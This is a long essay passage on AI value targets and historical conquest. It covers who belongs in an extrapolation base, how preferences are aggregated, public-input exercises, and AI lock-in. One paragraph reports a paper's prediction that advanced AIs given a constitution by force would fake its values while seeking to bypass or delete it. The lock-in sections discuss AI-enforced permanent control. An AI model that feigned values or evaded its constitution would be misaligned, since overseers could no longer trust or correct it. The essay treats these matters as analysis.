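Anyone who wants to return a decision to a wronged people has to say who now belongs to that people. The rule could be based on descent, presence on a certain date or length of residence, and each of these will favor one side. A remedy for an unjust demos therefore faces the democratic boundary problem again, and the parties will fight over the new rule for the same reason they fought over the original demos.

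A remedy is possible despite the regress. New Caledonia's parties accepted the referendum roll for the votes of 2018 and 2020, probably in part because they had settled its main rules twenty years earlier, when neither side could be sure who would win. The rules also relied largely on dates and addresses, which officials can check. In Western Sahara, the two sides argued over the electorate tribe by tribe, with a good idea of how each tribe would vote, and the evidence was often conflicting testimony from sheikhs.

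But a rule agreed long in advance can also last too long. Under the Nouméa Accord, if voters reject independence a third time, the parties will meet to consider the situation, and the existing arrangements will stay in force until they agree on new ones. This protects the Kanak people from having new terms forced on them, but it also lets a party that prefers the current roll keep it by refusing to agree to anything else.

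## Whose values an AI would serve: everyone alive, citizens or states

The designers of an AI meant to act on a population's values would face the same job as the officials who tried to draw up Western Sahara's electoral roll, but on a larger scale. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum (2024) divides the job into three decisions: whose values count (standing), how to find out what those people value (measurement), and how to combine the answers (aggregation). As with the choice of a demos, the designers cannot leave these decisions to the society itself.

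There are three obvious ways to decide whose values an AI should count. It could count every living person equally. It could count only the citizens of one state, most likely the one where its developers work. Or it could count states, with each government speaking for its people. Under the last two options, history directly determines who is included. History also had a large part in determining who is alive, although counting everyone seems to make borders irrelevant and so looks like the natural answer to the objection from conquest.

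*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Kevin Baum, 2025) gives a reason for developers to ask the public which rules an AI should follow. If developers knew the right rules, they could justify them by showing that they were correct. But reasonable people disagree about what is right, and even about whether such questions have a single right answer. Letting everyone affected decide is meant to justify the rules politically when no one can show that they are correct. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this always works, because it requires both that an AI's rules can coerce people and that a democratic procedure would make the coercion legitimate. Even if it works, a vote by the citizens of one state doesn't justify the rules in this way to people outside it.

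### Everyone now alive

CEV uses the widest of the three bases. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, defines the extrapolation base as all existing human beings and gives several reasons for this choice.

One reason to include everyone alive is fairness, which the page describes as trying not to be a jerk. Someone who extrapolates only their friends' wishes is being a jerk to everyone else. Another reason is to avoid a fight over who controls the AI, because people who expect to be left out have a reason to obstruct the project or build a rival. The page also argues that "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an option that people are likely to choose without negotiating because it stands out. For example, Alice would struggle to persuade Carol that the AI should follow Alice's idealised wishes rather than Bob's. She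 would have to show that her wishes are closer to Carol's, and at that point it is simpler to include all three.

The page then considers wider bases, starting with all mammals. It argues against including animals on the grounds that the extrapolation will protect them anyway if people would care about them after thinking it through, and that the animals' own idealised wishes might be very strange. Arbital acknowledges that both arguments would equally allow the project's contributors to leave out the rest of humanity. It relies more on a third argument, that animals are not supporting the project and cannot get angry about being excluded.

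Including people in the base because they could make trouble is awkward for anyone worried about conquest, since it gives a people that has lost its army, land and most of its members a weaker claim to inclusion than its conqueror has.

The treatment of the dead raises the same worry. The page mentions the physicist Leo Szilard and I. J. Good, a mathematician who wrote in the 1960s about machines that improve themselves. It cannot exclude Good on the grounds that he contributed nothing, and the wishes of dead humans would be much less alien than those of mammals. It still leaves out the dead, because the living are a simple group to define and can choose to include the dead later, and because Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us".

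Very young children and uncontacted tribes cannot protest either, yet the page includes them. The campaign group Survival International counted at least 196 uncontacted groups in 2025. The page argues that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring powerless dead ones, that these people will live in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might object, and that including them keeps the line simple. These reasons rest mostly on fairness rather than bargaining power. But if fairness requires including a tribe that has never heard of AI, the page needs a further argument for why it doesn't require including a tribe that settlers wiped out.

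### The case for a smaller base

A blunt argument for including fewer people's values is that the AI's builders would prefer the result. An online discussion titled *What?* is about whether Americans should include the Chinese in a coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). One commenter expects a much better outcome from extrapolating their own values and those of a few friends and some trusted authorities than from extrapolating the values of all Americans or all Chinese. Another replies that everyone else would prefer their own friends too, and that including more people is a compromise. The first answers that a small secret team racing its rivals doesn't need to compromise.

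Every rival can reason the same way, which weakens this argument. Each team does better by excluding the others, whatever the others do, but all of them may end up worse off than if they had agreed on a common base. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The commenters suggest agreements backed by surveillance, but they doubt that inspectors could find a project that might need only a few programmers in a few rooms.

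A more respectable proposal is to start with a small, distinguished group, such as living winners of the Nobel Prizes in science. Their values might conflict less, and a few hundred brains would be easier to study than eight billion. But scientific achievement is poor evidence of moral character, and most science laureates come from a few rich countries, several of which had empires. A random sample of humanity could also be small enough to study, and it would be much less biased.

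Arbital also takes seriously the possibility that most people's idealised wishes would be terrible. Suppose that 90% of people, even after perfect reflection, would want to own artificial people as slaves. The page proposes a check for this case:

1. The AI works out what everyone alive would want.
2. It separately works out what the project's contributors would want, weighted by contribution, and uses this only to accept or reject the first result.
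3. If the contributors' idealised wishes reject it, the AI removes those parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power, and puts the new result to the same test.
4. If that fails too, the AI shuts down safely.

This is much milder than letting the contributors decide everything, but it gives funders and engineers a veto that nobody else has. If they mostly live in a few countries, people in those countries will hold most of the veto power.

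Some commenters in *What?* doubt that a narrow base would matter much. A CEV that began with only Americans or only Chinese might reach roughly the same answer, if idealisation removes most of what divides them. But they think a cruder method, such as an ordinary vote, would produce a more parochial AI, and a team in a hurry would be more likely to use the cruder method.

### Equal weights and present influence

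A commenter on the Arbital page disputes that equal weight for the living is an obvious choice. In the commenter's example, Alice wants equal weight for each living person, while Bob wants it for every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight in proportion to current influence. Dennis wants to include everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to include future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these is a strong Schelling point.

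The commenter also argues that avoiding conflict is a reason against equal weights. If the aim is to give nobody a reason to fight, it would be natural to give each person enough influence to keep them cooperating. Equal weights would instead take away most of the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. The commenter then imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and wanting to treat people decently. The dictator could divide all resources equally or leave them where they are, and people could justifiably object to either.

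This seems right but incomplete. Neither choice is neutral, but present influence comes partly from land and wealth that some people hold because of conquest, so weighting by influence would give those people more say over the AI's values. That would ratify conquest in the sense of leaving its benefits where they fell. Equal weighting would at least remove the advantage of owning more.

The weights given to different people's values could still matter however much wealth a powerful AI created. According to the comment, that wealth could satisfy people who only want happy, normal lives, but many people also have wishes about the rest of the world, and these can conflict even if everyone is rich. The Sioux, for example, have refused money to settle their claim to the Black Hills.

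Commenters on *Moral Alignment*, an essay proposing that AI should serve all sentient beings, had a similar argument. One argued that inclusion in the base depends on whom the builders need to coordinate with, not on moral status. A critic replied that real bargaining would greatly over-represent heads of state and employees of AI companies, and that an ad hoc deal between a few powerful people is far more likely than equal weights. A defender of equal weights answered that a simple rule is easier to audit in an AI's instructions, and that haggling over a more complicated one could set off a race.

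The critic is probably right about what powerful people would agree to if left alone. This gives everyone else a good reason to press for equal weights, and it means a CEV of all humanity should not be mistaken for a forecast.

### Equal weight is not equal influence

The way designers combine people's wishes can change the result, even after they have decided whose wishes count. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* examines an AI that describes each person's preferences with a utility function, which gives a number to every possible outcome. The AI rescales the functions so that they all have the same variance, then picks the outcome with the highest total. Someone whose preferences are "spiky", meaning concentrated on very few outcomes, can outvote several people whose preferences are more even, although the method sounds like equal treatment.

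Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes, and Bob gives 1 to his favourite and 0 to the rest. His numbers have a standard deviation of √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.0995. After the AI rescales them to a standard deviation of 1, his favourite is about 10.05 units above everything else. Someone who gives 1 to half the outcomes and 0 to the others has a standard deviation of 0.5, so their gap is only 2 units. It takes six such people to outvote Bob.

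This might help a small people that cares intensely about one valley, but it would equally help a small group that strongly wants to keep them out.

Bargaining methods have a similar difficulty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a scheme for weighing moral theories in which delegates trade influence on matters they care little about for influence on what they care about most. Arbital suggests that a minority who care about animals could protect animals this way without taking control of the AI. But the result depends on what happens if bargaining fails. Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV proposals, pointed out that it is dangerous to assume that a random person would then become dictator.

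Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the heaven the others want is good. For each of the others, the dictator lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so they would rather have no future at all. In a note added to the page in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random-dictator starting point. Starting from the present situation would avoid the lottery, but would favour whoever holds the disputed land, as the long stalemate in Western Sahara favoured Morocco.

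### A divided people in three states

If states vote on whose values an AI serves, borders drawn by conquest can decide whether a people controls a vote. For example, three states might have 100 residents each, with a people of 30 divided so that 10 live in each state. If everyone votes with their own people and each state's majority casts its one vote, the divided people controls none of the three votes. If the borders were redrawn to give it a state of its own, the four states would have 90, 90, 90 and 30 residents, and it would control one vote of four.

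If we count persons instead, the people makes up 30 of 300, or 10%, on either map. But if it had 60 members before a conquest killed half of them, and the other 270 people would have been there anyway, then without the killing it would have made up 60 of 330, or about 18%.

| Who counts | People divided by the border | People with its own state |
|---|---|---|
| States, with one vote each | 0 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
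| Citizens of the state that builds the AI | 10% | 100% if its own state builds the AI, otherwise 0% |
| Every living person equally | 10% | 10% |
| Every person equally, had nobody been killed | 18% | 18% |

Counting every person equally removes the effect of the border but not of the killing. Counting states does almost the reverse. If all 60 had lived, 20 in each state of 110 people, the border would still have made them a minority in every state. They would have controlled no state's vote, so the killing did not change how many votes they controlled.

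The row for a single state's citizens shows a less obvious danger. While the people is divided, its members are at least a tenth of the base. If they gain independence and a neighbouring state then builds the AI, they drop out of the base and lose their influence over it. Small states therefore have a strong reason to object to any AI that serves only the citizens of the state that built it.

A vote by states can represent people very unequally. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The Kurds, who number tens of millions across Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, have no vote of their own. States are useful for carrying out a bargain because governments can sign and enforce agreements, but that does not show that each state should have equal weight in deciding it.

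Giving every people its own political unit would help those divided by borders but make cooperation harder. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* favours spreading power as widely as possible, provided that people can still coordinate on a large scale, for example through taxation. It warns against a world of millions of independent polities where nobody can compel contributions, because each would prefer the others to pay for what they all value. This position is compatible with counting individuals, since spreading power widely does not require a separate government for each group.

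### Killing that changes the count

Baum, one of the few writers on AI to discuss conquest as a source of bias, considers the genocide of Indigenous peoples in the Americas. They were once the only inhabitants, and without the genocide they would presumably still be a much larger share of the population. He argues that Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nonhuman life and future generations, so an AI that adds up the values of people alive today will give those concerns less weight because of the genocide. Unless the designers allow for this, he says, they effectively accept that might makes right.

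The argument about numbers does not depend on the broad generalisation about Indigenous values. But it is hard to know how much extra weight to give the survivors. In the example, designers could restore the missing share by counting each of the 30 survivors twice, which gives 60 of 330. But Baum notes that imported diseases would have killed many people in the Americas even if no European had meant any harm. If disease would have killed half of the 30 victims anyway, the people would have numbered 45 without the violence, and their share would have been 45 of 315, or about 14%. Nobody has reliable figures for how many victims of a real conquest would have died anyway.

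Weighting by descent is also open to the objection many Australians made to the Voice, that it gives living people unequal rights because of what others did. The designers would also have to decide who belonged to the conquered people. These are strong reasons against giving survivors extra votes in an AI's base, but not reasons to refuse them land, compensation or self-government.

Dennis's proposal to count everyone who ever lived would avoid rewarding the killing. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have been born, so the living would have about 7% of the weight. The dead also include the conquerors, the slave traders and everyone who thought they were justified, so it is not clear that the victims would gain much.

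The future incentive is more worrying than the past bias because it can still change what people do. Baum imagines two countries, one investing in AI research and the other in weapons. The first builds a powerful AI and instructs it to follow the values of everyone currently alive. The second then kills the first country's entire population, and the AI follows the killers' values. Baum thinks states would rarely kill on this scale just to influence an AI, but he can imagine it if the AI were powerful enough. A state could also use methods short of killing, such as forced sterilisation or policies to raise the birth rate of a favoured group. If AI systems had standing, someone could make copies of those with the opinions they favoured.

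Designers could reduce this incentive by fixing a date. Anyone alive on that date would keep their weight even if someone later killed them, with relatives or compatriots perhaps exercising it for them, and nobody could gain weight by having more children or copying more machines. This would work best if the date came before most governments knew that the AI mattered. New Caledonia's frozen roll dealt with migration in roughly the same way, and a fixed date would have the same defect, because people born after it would have to live with a decision they had no part in.

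### Which publics have developers asked?

No company has built anything like CEV, but several have asked samples of the public how their systems should behave. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The online platform they used grouped participants by how they voted. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic then trained a research model on the statements that had broad support across the groups.

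Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) add in *Democratic AI is Possible* that Anthropic later used one of the resulting clauses to train a model it released. They rank such exercises from 0 to 5 by how much power the public gets. At level 0 the company decides alone, at level 1 the public's answers inform the company, and at level 3 the results bind it. Collective Constitutional AI informed Anthropic but did not bind it.

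The sample excluded everyone outside the United States and gave little representation to small nations within it. Even on the broadest count of Native Americans, a perfectly representative sample of 1,000 would have included only about 29. Requiring support across opinion groups stops one group from imposing its views, but it also makes it hard for a minority to get anything adopted that the others do not already accept. For example, the statement that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities failed this test.

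Other companies have sampled different publics. Ovadya and colleagues mention exercises by Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University ran a forum on generative AI with members of the public in four countries. Google DeepMind's STELA project held discussions with groups it considered under-represented in the United States. OpenAI first funded outside teams to design ways of collecting public input. In 2025 it ran its own survey about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, then adopted some changes based on the answers and declined others.

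| Exercise | Who took part | Some of those outside the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 adults in the United States | Everyone in other countries |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Everyone in Africa and Asia |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Women's, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian groups in the United States | Native Americans as a group |
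| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in 19 countries | People in most of the world's countries |

These exercises sampled residents, so long-term immigrants could in principle take part without citizenship, which made them more inclusive than a national election. But none was designed to reach refugees in camps or people without a state, such as the Sahrawis near Tindouf. The UN refugee agency knows of about 4.4 million stateless people and thinks the true number is much higher. A perfectly random sample of 1,000 people from the whole world would probably include at most one of those 4.4 million.

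Ovadya and colleagues treat the "constituent population" as an initial input to a democratic process, along with the question the process has to answer. Moving up their scale gives that population more power but does not determine who should belong to it. At level 5 the public would control even how decisions are made, but somebody would still have had to choose the first public.

The objection from conquest applies only weakly when a company surveys the public about rules it can revise. If the 1,000 Americans Anthropic consulted in 2023 were too narrow a sample, the company can ask other people later, and users can complain in the meantime. The objection would apply much more strongly if a developer used the same 1,000 people to set the goals of a system that nobody could correct afterward.

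### National averages as a yardstick

Researchers often measure whose values a model already reflects by comparing its answers with national surveys. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), by Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, used 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two large international surveys. For each question, it compared the probability a Claude model gave to each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the model to answer as someone from a particular country moved its answers closer to that country's, though the new answers sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably move the model's answers closer to those of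 that language's speakers.

Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), which compared five OpenAI models with survey data from 107 countries and territories. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. For the newer models, naming a country or territory in the prompt brought the answers closer to its survey results in 71% to 81% of them. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models, so the results may not apply to current ones.

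The World Values Survey samples adults in private households whatever their citizenship, so it includes many non-citizens but misses people in refugee camps. Its organisers still have to decide which people to group together. In the most recent completed round, they surveyed Northern Ireland separately from Great Britain.

National averages can hide a divided people. In the three-state example, the divided people make up a tenth of each national sample, so a model could closely match all three countries' averages while getting almost all of that people's answers wrong. Researchers can avoid this by reporting results by language or ethnic group, but the samples within each country are often too small for this.

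### National AI programmes

Governments have also begun to build or commission models for their own populations, usually to support national languages and depend less on American and Chinese companies. These aims affect whose words a model learns from, though they are different from choosing whose values it serves.

Apertus, released in September 2025 by two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre, comes closest to having a national value target. Its developers wrote a charter of principles for sensitive questions, drawing on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus, and checked it with a small survey of Swiss residents. Surveying residents rather than only citizens matters because more than a quarter of residents are not citizens. The developers trained Apertus on text in more than 1,000 languages, and anyone can download and modify it.

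In April 2025, the Indian government selected the company Sarvam AI to build a national language model. BharatGen, another publicly funded project, presented a model in February 2026 that covers the 22 languages listed in the constitution. The census counts about 97% of Indians as having one of these as their mother tongue, but it groups many smaller languages under larger ones. Sylheti, spoken on both sides of the 1947 border, is not on the list, and the census counts its speakers under Bengali.

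Spain's ALIA programme, which began in January 2025, covers Catalan, Basque and Galician as well as Spanish. People in the French Basque Country can use its models but can't vote for the government that pays for them. Latam-GPT, which a Chilean research centre launched in February 2026 with partners across Latin America, shows that a language model doesn't have to belong to one state.

A people can also build its own tools. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, trained a speech-recognition system on recordings from Māori speakers and kept control of the data because it feared that outside companies would otherwise profit from the language. This gives Māori more control than a tenth or a fifth of the places in a national sample would, but no say in how the largest models behave.

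Some governments set values for models more directly. China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity, which restricts what a service can say about Tibet or Taiwan. An American executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The Chinese rules come much closer to giving one state control over its citizens' AI, because they cover services the public uses and the American order covers only government purchases. In both cases officials chose the values, and citizens had at most an indirect say.

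### Asking a model whose land it is

Researchers can test more directly whether a model accepts the results of conquest by asking it about disputed territory. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2024), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, collected 251 disputed territories from Wikipedia and wrote multiple-choice questions about which claimant each one belongs to. They asked several models each question in the languages of the claimant countries, such as Chinese, Tagalog and Vietnamese for the Spratly Islands, using 49 languages in all.

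The models often answered the same question differently in the three languages, whereas a person who spoke all three would presumably give the same answer in each. Changing the instructions accompanying a question could increase or reduce this bias. A user may therefore get an answer that suits their own country without knowing that a user across the border gets the opposite one. Google Maps has deliberately done something similar, showing Kashmir's outer border as a solid line to users in India and as a dashed line to users elsewhere.

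In later work on multilingual retrieval, Li and colleagues paired 720 questions about the disputes with about 14,000 Wikipedia documents for models to read. Models answered more consistently when given documents in several languages than when given only documents in the language of the question. This is encouraging because it suggests that some of the bias comes from seeing one side's account. But consistent answers can still be unfair, since a model that always named whoever controls the land would side with every successful conqueror.

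Governments have begun to run their own political tests of AI models. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The test covered more than territory, and an American agency decided which narratives were misleading. The result is what one would expect from China's rules, but a test by researchers from countries with no stake in the rivalry between the US and China would be more convincing.

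Multiple-choice tests also leave out some of the peoples with the strongest complaints. If the only options are the states that claim a territory, nobody can answer that the Black Hills belong to the Sioux. Comparing answers across languages would reveal little about Western Sahara, because Moroccans and Sahrawis both use Arabic. A good answer for most disputed places would include who controls the land, who else claims it, how control changed hands and what courts have decided, but a test that accepts only one name will mark that answer wrong.

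## Whether an AI would make the results of conquest permanent

An unfair AI value target would do most harm if nobody could change it later, or if nobody with the power to change it ever wanted to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of possible harms, points out that AI systems would have even worse moral defects if developers had trained them in the 1960s, and that many people at the time would have seen no problem. An AI built in 1965 to serve the citizens of existing states would have counted Estonians as Soviet citizens and used official Australian population figures that left out Aboriginal people. People changed both within three decades, but they might not have been able to if a powerful AI had been enforcing the arrangements of 1965.

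### What lock-in means

The fullest account of this danger is *AGI and Lock-In* by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), which the research organisation Forethought published in full the next year. They define a feature of humanity's long-term future as locked in at a particular time if its outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Examples include human extinction and global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower range than before and are very unlikely to adopt any others. They use this term only for changes that last at least millions of years. *Here Are The Pathways* uses a looser definition that requires only centuries, which is still longer than anyone waiting for land will live.

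The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in as the point after which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on whose abilities one considers. Suppose a majority could vote at any time to return a conquered valley, but predictably never will. The valley's fate is then locked in on Finnveden and colleagues' definition, though arguably not on Ord's. The philosopher William MacAskill similarly says in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that some of the central cases of lock-in are those in which powerful people could change course but won't.

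### How an AI could hold on to a goal

The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Its three parts concern what AGI would make feasible, not what is likely to happen.

An institution with AGI could preserve its goals by storing whole artificial minds that had learned them in detail, and could consult those minds about cases nobody had foreseen. By contrast, nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a dilemma that a new technology creates, because they didn't write down enough of their views. Storing many copies of the minds would protect them from damage. If each copy of a record had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies would be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000.

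The second part is carrying out the goal faithfully. Nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably loyal, but Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of this problem. The AI would not need to be smarter than people, and an institution that could ban rival systems could afford slow and expensive ones. An AI's values might still drift as it learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could start fresh copies of the original AI for each important decision, give them the evidence in different orders and compare their answers. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. An institution that feared drift enough could also stop its AIs from considering troublesome arguments, which might include a conquered people's case for getting its land back.

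The third part, on preventing disruption, assumes a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of loyal AIs, and tries to keep its power for as long as possible. Loyal AIs could run its army, factories and offices, and could easily outnumber its opponents, so the institution could watch everyone closely enough to stop a revolt.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and third parts solid but are less certain of the second, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, since it could avoid change by giving up economic growth and new technology. Barring an encounter with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

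### Doubts about the argument

The argument depends on AGI, and AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises leading figures in AI for treating its arrival as inevitable. This is a good reason not to read the argument as a forecast, but it does not show that lock-in would be infeasible if AGI did arrive. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that even a power that came to dominate the Earth would face competition from aliens in about a billion years. He may be right, but competition that far off makes no practical difference to a refugee near Tindouf.

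*Against Coercion* (2026) challenges the part that Finnveden and colleagues are least sure of. It predicts, but does not show experimentally, that if developers force a written constitution on advanced AIs, the AIs will pretend to hold its values while looking for ways to delete or bypass it. If this is right, nobody could fix an AI's target permanently by force, but a dispossessed people would not necessarily gain. The paper expresses hope that AIs which came to value their own autonomy would respect human autonomy. Finnveden and colleagues think rule by AIs with bad goals is the likelier outcome if nobody solves the problem of loyalty.

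An institution might also not care about keeping its power. Many writers expect almost any capable AI to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. This claim is known as instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences of the claim establishes a version strong enough to show that AIs are likely to disempower humanity. If he is right, lock-in is less likely to happen by accident. But people could still build an AI to keep themselves in power, and a government that holds disputed land has an obvious motive to do so.

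The assumption of worldwide dominance seems the most doubtful, since no institution has it today, but making a conquest permanent may not require it. MacAskill points out that a single country could use AGI to lock in its own constitution. A state that wants to keep an annexed province only needs to dominate that province and be able to defend it. Lock-in might also happen without a deliberate plan. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes governments that hand more and more decisions to AI systems until values from 2026 become fixed in them. The paper mostly asserts that this will happen, but one can imagine a milder version in which an AI runs the land registry and the citizenship register, and no official still knows how to question an entry.

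### The argument for permanence

Applied to conquest, the argument has six steps.

1. An AI value target fixes, at some date, whose values count.
2. Past conquests helped determine who those people are and what they own.
3. When people have corrected the results of conquest, they have often relied on outside pressure, revolt or generational change.
4. An AI that enforces its target could close those routes.
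5. The remaining claims could then succeed only with the consent of the people the target counts, who would often be those the wrong favoured.
6. Where these people refuse, the results of the conquest last as long as the AI's power does.

A target can satisfy step 1 without listing names. A rule such as "the citizens of this state, whoever they are at the time" would include children and immigrants but still exclude an expelled people.

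Finnveden and colleagues identify four past sources of instability, which can be used to test steps 3 and 4. Their examples are mostly of regimes and ideologies, such as the defeat of Nazi Germany and the spread of Protestantism by the printing press. The table matches each source to a correction from the history of conquest.

| Source of instability | A correction it helped to bring about | How an AI could remove it |
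|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Latvia dropped its slow timetable for naturalisation in 1998, under international pressure | The state no longer depends on outsiders, or one institution rules everywhere |
| Ageing and death | Australia's High Court rejected the idea of land without owners in 1992 | Rulers live on, or AIs preserve their views |
| New technology and social change | Colonial rule in Africa lost its legitimacy and most colonies became independent | New ideas no longer give anyone the means to win power |
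| Internal rebellion | Eritrean rebels defeated the Ethiopian army in 1991 | AIs replace soldiers and police who might change sides |

None of these corrections had a single cause. The High Court's judges were younger than the colonial officials, but they also had new arguments and new evidence. Ageing may also matter less than one might think. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. But a dictator can fall in a coup, while a settler majority usually changes its mind only slowly. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new people who grow up without too much pressure to share their elders' views. If parents or governments could choose the values of the next generation, the grandchildren of settlers might never question how the family got its farm.

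The fourth row is probably the clearest. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones.

Step 3 includes the word "often" because some corrections needed none of these routes. India and Bangladesh exchanged their enclaves by agreement, and the Yurok recovered their forest by purchase. An AI that enforced the existing order would have had no reason to stop either one. The argument therefore mainly concerns claims that would require the beneficiaries to give up something they want to keep. As Finnveden and colleagues point out, preventing a revolt does not require abolishing elections, so people might still be able to change the system by voting. But a permanent minority such as Indigenous Australians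 can win a vote only with the majority's consent (step 5).

Closing these routes would also do some good. Foreign armies and armed rebels have carried out many more conquests than they have reversed, so an AI that stopped them would prevent future annexations. But it would also protect whoever held the land when the AI took power. Governments that saw that date coming would have a reason to take what they could beforehand. MacAskill notes a similar effect if new technology makes defence permanently easier than attack, because the first division of resources could then last indefinitely.

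### Would idealised citizens give the land back?

The main reply is that CEV would follow people's idealised wishes rather than their present ones. Idealised citizens would know how their state acquired its land and would have considered every argument about it. They might order the AI to repair the injustice, or to include the people left out of the extrapolation base.

Arbital gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulets but could give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation. It also asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had been the first to build a superintelligence. If they had given it their values directly, it would have pursued glorious deaths in battle. CEV is meant to let such people outgrow their mistakes, so it is a better target than the present opinions of any citizenry.

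How far idealisation would help depends on why people keep the land. Knowledge and reflection remove mistakes and self-deception, but they do not obviously remove an interest in keeping what one has. Many Soviet migrants to Estonia did not know how it had become part of their country, and knowing could well have changed what they wanted. But a farmer on New Zealand's South Island might know exactly how little the Crown paid Ngāi Tahu for the land, understand all the arguments, be honest about their own motives, and still want to leave the farm to their children.

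The farmer may be right. If Waldron's supersession thesis applies to this farm, keeping it is no longer unjust and idealisation has nothing to correct. But the farmer is judging their own case. Finnveden and colleagues allow that thoughtful institutions might converge on similar conclusions wherever they started, for example because there are objective moral truths to discover. In that case it would hardly matter who was in the base. If people's idealised wishes still differ, the base matters a great deal, and a base of mostly beneficiaries will probably lean towards keeping the land. Idealised beneficiaries would probably offer apologies, money and empty land quite readily, but be much slower to give up homes or political control.

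The same problem affects the hope that people already in the base would widen it, because those outside would have no say in whether they were included. Latvia's citizens did vote to make naturalisation easier for non-citizens in 1998, but under foreign pressure that a dominant AI would not face.

The designers might also interfere. Arbital discusses whether they should look at the result of CEV before running it. A check could catch a disastrous error, but it would also tempt them to overrule a result they merely disliked, as the Greeks might have if they had seen a future without glorious deaths. A plan to return disputed land might equally alarm designers whose own city stood on it.

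### When the wishes do not agree

An AI following CEV is supposed to act only where people's idealised wishes cohere, meaning roughly that most people would want the same thing, and to leave other matters alone. Arbital's example is that the AI should prevent people's destruction, because nearly everyone would want that, but stay out of pizza toppings, because people might never agree on them.

Arbital does not apply this rule to borders, so what follows is an inference. If the idealised wishes of Moroccans and Sahrawis still conflicted over Western Sahara, the AI would leave the territory alone. This approach lets everyone choose their own pizza topping, but it leaves land with whoever already holds it. Nearly everyone would also want the AI to prevent wars, so it would probably stop the losing side from retaking the land by force. Together, the two rules would protect existing possession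 without deciding who ought to have the land. The Roman praetor did much the same, but the loser could still sue for ownership.

A defender of CEV can reply that a small group with strong wishes may still outweigh a larger one. Arbital gives people who care about animals as a likely example. Suppose 90 people want to keep a valley with strength 1 and 10 people want it back with strength 12. If the AI adds up the strengths, the 10 get the valley back, by 120 to 90. If it requires broad agreement first, the 90 keep the valley, because there is no such agreement. Who gets the valley therefore depends on how the designers define coherence, even though that sounds like a technical matter.

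A better defence is that people who disagree about an outcome can still agree on a method for deciding it. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but both trust experiments. Mali and Burkina Faso did something like this when they took their border dispute to the International Court of Justice. But in most disputes over conquest, people also disagree about the method, as they did over Northern Ireland's electorate. Idealised people might be fairer about this than their governments have been. If they could agree on a tribunal, CEV would not have to leave the border unchanged.

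### Why some stability is worth having

An AI that treated every border as always open to revision would be dangerous too. African governments made the Cairo pledge of 1964 because they feared endless border disputes, and Somalia's war for the Ogaden showed that the fear was reasonable. Powerful AI could make such fears worse.

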